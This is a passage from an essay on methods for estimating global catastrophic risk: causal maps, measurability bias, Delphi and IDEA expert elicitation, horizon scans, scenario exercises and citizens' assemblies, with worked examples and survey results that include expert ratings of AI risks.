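The interaction matters most when the first hazard is common and usually survivable, as one would expect a risk factor to be. It can also change priorities. With independent hazards, preventing all harvest failures would lower the total by nine percentage points, from 19% to 10%. In the case that gives 27%, it would lower the total by 17 points, also to 10%.

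The last row shows how an analyst could go wrong. Someone who put the risk from war at 10% may already have included wars over food. In that case the arrow adds no risk and only makes the two kinds of collapse more likely to occur together, which slightly raises the chance that neither happens. A causal map can alert an analyst to the interaction, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether an existing estimate already includes it.

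### What Richards and colleagues left out

The map by Richards and colleagues includes several factors to which researchers rarely assign a probability, such as political instability, social tension and the fragility of institutions. In this respect it covers vulnerability and response better than most published estimates.

Measurement still influenced what went into the map. Richards and colleagues define a collapse as a lasting loss of population, identity or institutions, and list six contributors to it: deaths from hunger and other natural causes, deaths in conflict, emigration, and the loss of social norms, political structures and economic value. They searched only for the first three, which concern population, partly because these are easier to isolate and to measure consistently across countries. This is a clear case of measurability bias in the choice of outcomes, though they state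 it openly and suggest that someone repeat the search with the other three. Institutions still appear on the map as causes and effects, but in less detail. A search for studies of failing governments might have added loops that this one missed.

They also accepted only works that use data, which excluded reviews and essays. Some of that material got in indirectly, through the literature reviews of the works they kept.

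The thickness of an arrow shows how much evidence supports it, but readers could easily mistake it for the strength of the effect. Nearly half of the works are about conflict, and Richards and colleagues think this group uses statistics heavily because of interest in the carefully compiled datasets on war. Good data may therefore have made some arrows thicker. Richards and colleagues point out that an important effect nobody has studied would have a thin arrow or none. Hunger may also contribute to war less often than the map suggests if researchers tend to choose countries where war broke out.

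The map doesn't rank anything either, so a government that wants to prevent a collapse would learn from it that food prices, infrastructure, trade and migration all matter, but not where to spend first. Richards and colleagues value the map for bringing together knowledge from separate fields, which is useful because existential risk researchers seldom cite work on war.

### Attempts to rank, simulate and validate

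One way to rank the variables is to treat the map as a network and calculate which are most central, for example by counting their arrows. McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying a Systems Map*, did this for a map of childhood obesity that groups of people had drawn together. Known causes of obesity came out as the most central, which could be explained by people being likely to draw more arrows around causes they already know about. *Systems Modeling of the Water-Energy-Food-Ecosystems Nexus*, a study of a dry region in southern Spain, also used a network to look for the best points to intervene, and counted every arrow equally.

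Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* that this practice leads to false inference. For example, if Richards and colleagues had kept water and land separate in their map, every variable connected to natural resources would have gained an arrow and might have seemed more important, although nothing in the world would have changed. Mapmakers also have to choose between direct and indirect routes, which also changes the number of arrows. In *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients’ Demand*, a study of unnecessary health care, researchers preferred the indirect routes that experts described after some discussion, because these contained more information.

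Other mapmakers require a minimum level of support for each arrow. *Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a study in Ethiopia, kept an arrow only if at least three participants mentioned the effect and it came up in at least two separate interviews or group discussions. This rule filters out one person's odd opinion and simplifies the map. But it measures agreement rather than importance, so it can keep trivial effects that many people mention and drop a decisive one that only two noticed.

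A simulation replaces each arrow with an equation, so it can show how large an effect is and how long it takes. World3 does this for the world as a whole, but it has no separate countries and so no food trade, migration or war between them. It also measures collapse only by deaths from causes such as hunger and pollution. *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality* (Richards, Gauch and Allwood, 2023) models how many people might starve in different countries under an artificial scenario of 8 to 12 degrees of warming or more by 2100. Starvation is the only one of the three outcomes on the earlier map with a well-established threshold, since nutritionists know roughly how much food a person needs to survive. Nobody has found a comparable threshold for when hungry people start to fight or leave. Building a simulation can therefore bring back the preference for measurable factors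 that the map partly avoided.

*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) presents a more abstract model. It represents crises as a list of quantities that change over time, and defines a polycrisis as a situation in which at least two of them are growing. This gives researchers a more objective way to compare sets of crises. On that definition alone, however, two mild problems that grow slowly would count as a polycrisis, while a single enormous one would not.

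Researchers often validate a map by showing it to the people who helped make it. *Use of systems thinking and adapted group model building methods*, a study of technology for older people with diabetes, interviewed workshop participants about what the diagram had missed and which parts mattered most. This checks whether the map matches the participants' experience, but they could all be wrong about the causes. *From Interviews to Equations* (2025) simulated engineering students' engagement based on interviews. The researchers had no numerical data for comparison, so they checked whether the results agreed with educational theory and earlier studies. In the simulation, motivation and confidence rose while dissatisfaction fell, as expected. Such agreement is weak evidence, because modellers who know the expected result can easily choose equations that produce it.

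A study of student engagement could follow some students and compare them with the simulation. Nobody can do that for a global collapse, but researchers could partly test a causal map by drawing it from half of the well-documented famines of the past century, then checking whether it helps them predict which of the other famines led to war or mass emigration. Even if it did, the test would support the map only for famines in which the rest of the world could still send food.

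## Expert and public judgement where data are missing

Where records are missing, researchers depend on judgement, whether they publish a probability or draw a causal map. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' judgements. Like simpler surveys, it needs no records, so it could reduce measurability bias, but only if the procedure makes the judgements more accurate than ordinary opinion.

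### The Delphi technique and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without a meeting that senior or talkative people could dominate. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which suggests the technique for important decisions at AI companies, describes roughly these steps:

1. The organisers write questions about specific events, each with a deadline.
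2. They recruit experts.
3. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
4. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names.
5. The experts revise their answers if they wish.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a version of elicitation that grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts investigate a question, give private estimates and see how these compare with other people's. They then discuss the differences with a facilitator and make a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the results. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and let them challenge each other's evidence.

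When the answer is a quantity, organisers ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first makes people consider extreme cases before they settle on a best guess. For the probability of a single event, organisers drop the question about confidence, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a degree of belief.

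Suppose three experts estimate how many of the ten largest wheat exporters would restrict exports after a huge eruption. Their best guesses are 2, 6 and 7, which average 5. In the discussion, the first expert learns that the question covers export taxes as well as bans and changes her guess to 5, which raises the average to 6. The second expert is 60% confident that the number is between 4 and 9. To compare his range with those of the others, an analyst can convert it to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from his best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives a range of 3.3 to 10.

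### Whether the procedures improve accuracy

In a 2001 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups' final answers were more accurate than the average of people's first, independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties.

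*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a 2018 test on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their estimates after the events. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. The four-part question also helps, but it doesn't eliminate overconfidence. In three studies that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published in 2010, ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only about 68% of the time.

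Averaging improves accuracy because the squared error of a group's average equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. The table shows three pairs of experts who estimate a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Estimates | Group average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
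| 2 and 20 | 11 | 82 | 81 | 1 |
| 20 and 38 | 29 | 442 | 81 | 361 |

The experts who guessed 2 and 20 are on average less accurate than those who guessed 14 and 16, but their errors nearly cancel when their guesses are averaged. The experts who guessed 20 and 38 disagree just as much, but both guesses are too high, so averaging them helps little. For human extinction, nobody can tell whether a panel's errors cancel or are all in the same direction.

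The tests therefore give good support for using these procedures to remove misunderstandings and individual error, which can affect any question, but little support for trusting the resulting probability of an unprecedented event. Hemming and colleagues report that nobody can predict which conservation experts will be reliable, but that past performance on similar questions identifies the most valuable ones. No similar questions about human extinction have known answers, and the forecasting tournament on existential risk had the same difficulty.

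### A Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Delphi technique to 24 risks from AI. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations added no further safeguards, and again if governments and companies took cost-effective measures. These five risks had the highest average severity:

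| Risk | No further safeguards | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

AI companies' usual tests cover parts of the first two rows but none of the political and economic conditions in the next two. The experts still gave those conditions probabilities similar to those in the first two rows.

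The percentages look alarming partly because the study defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005, with about $125 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, which used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. They stress that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

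The severity scale may have introduced measurability bias. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on one type of harm, for example financial losses if these were easy to quantify. The scale also had no category for harm to AI systems themselves. The experts rated that risk anyway, but interpreted it so differently that the researchers left it out of their main charts. Expert ratings can cover factors that have no data, but still neglect harms that the rating scale leaves out.

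### The 2024 horizon scan

A horizon scan looks for developments that could become important but get little attention. Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) carried one out with 32 scientists for *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks*. Florian Jehn, who took part, describes it in *What could go wrong?*. The participants proposed 96 global issues that they thought people were overlooking, then cut the list to the 15 that a majority considered most important. Grouped by subject, these were:

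| Main subject | Issues chosen |
|---|---|
| Politics and society | Governments losing the capacity to act; worsening collective judgement about facts; displacement by climate change; political radicalisation driven by environmental damage |
| Technology's effects on politics and society | Surveillance states; generative AI making truth hard to recognise |
| Weapons and other technologies | AI in nuclear weapons systems; AI in biological arms races; autonomous weapons; collisions between satellites; termination shock |
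| Connected systems | Cascading failures in food supply; loss of a major trade hub |
| Environment | Weakening of the ocean's ability to absorb carbon; widespread heat stress |

Six of the 15 issues mainly concern politics or society, and five mainly concern technologies. About half of the 15 build up gradually. By contrast, Sepasspour's list of the eight most often mentioned catastrophic risks contains no political failures. The difference is partly due to the question, since people asked for overlooked issues will avoid the famous ones. But the scan shows that specialists in catastrophic risk can name slow and social factors when asked.

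Some of the chosen issues are easy to measure. The case for including declining government capacity refers to growing debt and falling trust in institutions, and both have long data series. Other issues, including heat stress and autonomous weapons, already have large literatures. For these, "overlooked" must mean that people overlook their possible role in a global catastrophe. The scan gives no probabilities, so a funder can't conclude from it that government capacity deserves more money than pandemics.

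Other panels produced different lists. For a UN study, Stauffer and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts about 302 hazards and, after further consultation, identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including armed conflict between countries. The 900 people surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2025 report thought misinformation would be the most severe risk over two years and extreme weather over ten. In a Delphi survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024), participants judged three of 40 risks potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and humans' loss of power. The results of these surveys depend heavily on the period considered, the question asked and the people surveyed.

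### Scenario exercises

A scenario describes how events might unfold, so it can include decisions and responses that a list of risks leaves out. Davies et al. (2024) describe ParEvo, an online process for writing alternative futures as a group. A facilitator writes an opening, and each participant anonymously adds a paragraph. In each later round, participants read the contributions so far and each choose one to continue. Some stories branch, and others end because nobody continues them. At the end, participants can evaluate the stories, for instance by how likely and how desirable they are.

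The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge used ParEvo in November 2021 to explore how governments might regulate biotechnology research, and in April 2022 applied the method to its own field. Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) report the stories from the second exercise in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*. The stories dealt with conflict and reconciliation, who brings about change, and what the field's work leads to. The paper concluded that the field needs to find ways to resolve conflicts, plan for how its research might affect the risks it studies, and decide how to tell whether it is making progress. The exercise did not estimate any risk, but it raised problems that a probability survey would probably have missed.

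Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues modelled the world's ecological, technological and social systems in *Polycrisis Core Model* (2025) and found three distinct, probable outcomes for 2040. Human wellbeing deteriorates in two of them and improves enormously in the third. A planner could check whether a policy would help in all three without first deciding which is most likely.

The UN's *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* starts from the ten risks that survey respondents considered most interconnected and combines them with different levels of international cooperation:

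| Scenario | Cooperation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | None | Natural hazards with cascading effects |
| Status quo | Uncoordinated | Global disinformation attack |
| Progress | Improved | New pandemic |
| Breakthrough | Strong | Global cybersecurity incident |

These scenarios focus on the response, but the event changes along with the level of cooperation, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from cooperation. Four versions of the same pandemic, differing only in the level of cooperation, would make a clearer comparison.

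Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen after a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%). Each added step should lower the estimate. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 17% chance of coming true.

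Scenario writers can reply that they are looking for possibilities and weaknesses, and that several contrasting stories are less likely to mislead than one. This defence works if nobody later treats the most memorable story as a forecast.

### Shared blind spots

The results of all these methods depend on who takes part. Luke Kemp is an author of the horizon scan, the ParEvo study, the 2025 model and *Democratising Risk*. Carla Zoe Cremer, David Manheim and Jehn are also authors of the scan, and Manheim took part in the Delphi study of AI risks. Because of this overlap, agreement between two exercises is weaker evidence than it would be if the people involved had never worked together. The overlap is natural in a small field and doesn't make any of the results wrong.

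Structured methods reduce some of these problems. Wintle et al. (2024) recommend them to counter the biases of people who scan for new issues, and say that systematic searches improve on what participants happen to suggest. Wintle et al. also expect AI tools to help by searching without a human scanner's biases, though a tool trained on existing publications may have the same gaps as the literature. Anonymity makes it easier for panel members to disagree with a famous colleague, but it can't make up for knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

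### Cremer and Kemp's proposals

Hemming and colleagues restrict elicitation to questions of fact, but value judgements are hard to keep out. Saeri and colleagues' scale puts a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. US government agencies typically use a value of over $10 million per death prevented when assessing safety rules. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. Knowing more about AI would not help an expert weigh deaths against financial losses.

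Cremer and Kemp want more people to make such choices. In *Democratising Risk* they propose that researchers separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical questions of why extinction would be bad and which societies are worth preserving. They also want the field to recruit people who differ in class, ideology, religion, nationality and profession, and to avoid steep hierarchies and conflicts of interest. The field's policy recommendations would then go to deliberative assemblies and a wider group of citizens for approval.

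One of their reasons is fairness, since everyone would bear the consequences. They argue that the field's most influential ideas come from an unusual moral outlook. They note that in one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results.

Cremer and Kemp also expect diverse groups to make better judgements. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a theorem and computer simulations that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and has little bearing on real groups. It assumes that whenever the group is stuck on a wrong answer, at least one member can find a better one, which rules out a blind spot that everyone shares. Diversity makes such blind spots less likely, so recommending diverse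 groups is still sensible, but the theorem doesn't show how much greater diversity would improve forecasts of extinction.

Cremer and Kemp's remaining reason is that voters can block dangerous responses. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation, and Cremer and Kemp fear that an autocrat could use such ideas. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. But governments may use more powers when a disaster is already going badly, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

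### What citizens' assemblies have done

Cremer and Kemp cite citizens' assemblies on climate change as a working example. In France, 150 people selected by lot to reflect the population met over seven weekends from October 2019 to June 2020. The government had asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. After hearing from experts, they made 149 proposals, including a law against ecocide (severe destruction of the environment). The government weakened or dropped many of the proposals. In 2021 the members rated how close the government's decisions would bring France to the target, and the average score was 2.5 out of 10.

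A Global Assembly tried something similar in 2021 with 100 people from around the world, also chosen by lottery. They met online and wrote a declaration on the climate and ecological crisis, which likewise called for ecocide to become a crime. Each member represented nearly 80 million people, and no government had to respond.

Both assemblies show that ordinary people can work through a technical subject and agree on detailed policies. They are weaker evidence about existential risk, because the French members started from an emissions target and didn't have to decide how much to spend on a danger that may never arise or whose existence experts dispute.

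Critics doubt that the public knows enough for that. They seem to be right about probabilities, given how much the surveyed graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction depended on the format and examples. But an assembly doesn't need to estimate probabilities, because its members can hear the experts' range and then decide which risks are acceptable, who should pay to reduce them and how much freedom they would give up for safety. Cremer and Kemp add that people often become more concerned and readier to act after deliberating.

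The organisers still choose which experts speak, so an assembly can overlook the same risks the experts do. People in other countries and future generations have no vote in a national assembly, though they may bear much of the risk. Assemblies are also slow, so they could help in the first days of a pandemic only if they had set the rules beforehand.

### When a ranking or a description is more useful than a number

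Words are a poor way to express likelihood. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of their senior colleagues, asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Even a rough numerical range would have exposed the disagreement before the report went out.

Words are better than numbers for explaining how something could go wrong. A government that wants to keep food trade going after a volcanic eruption needs to know which ministry could ban exports and what would persuade it not to. A 30% probability of an export ban doesn't provide this information, but the reasons experts give in a Delphi study might.

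A ranking is enough for choosing what to investigate next, as in the horizon scan, because a mistake wastes little more than research time. It is less suitable for dividing a large budget, since it doesn't show how far apart the items are. The top five AI risks in the Delphi study had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means almost nothing. Rankings also change with the question. When the same experts chose the three risks that worried them most, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by severity.

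A decision needs a precise probability only if the added precision could change the decision. Suppose a grain reserve costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of losses in a global famine. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of such a famine during the reserve's lifetime is above 0.5%. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, both estimates support the purchase, and further argument would only delay it. If they say 0.1% and 2%, the decision depends on who is right, and a more careful elicitation could be worth paying for.
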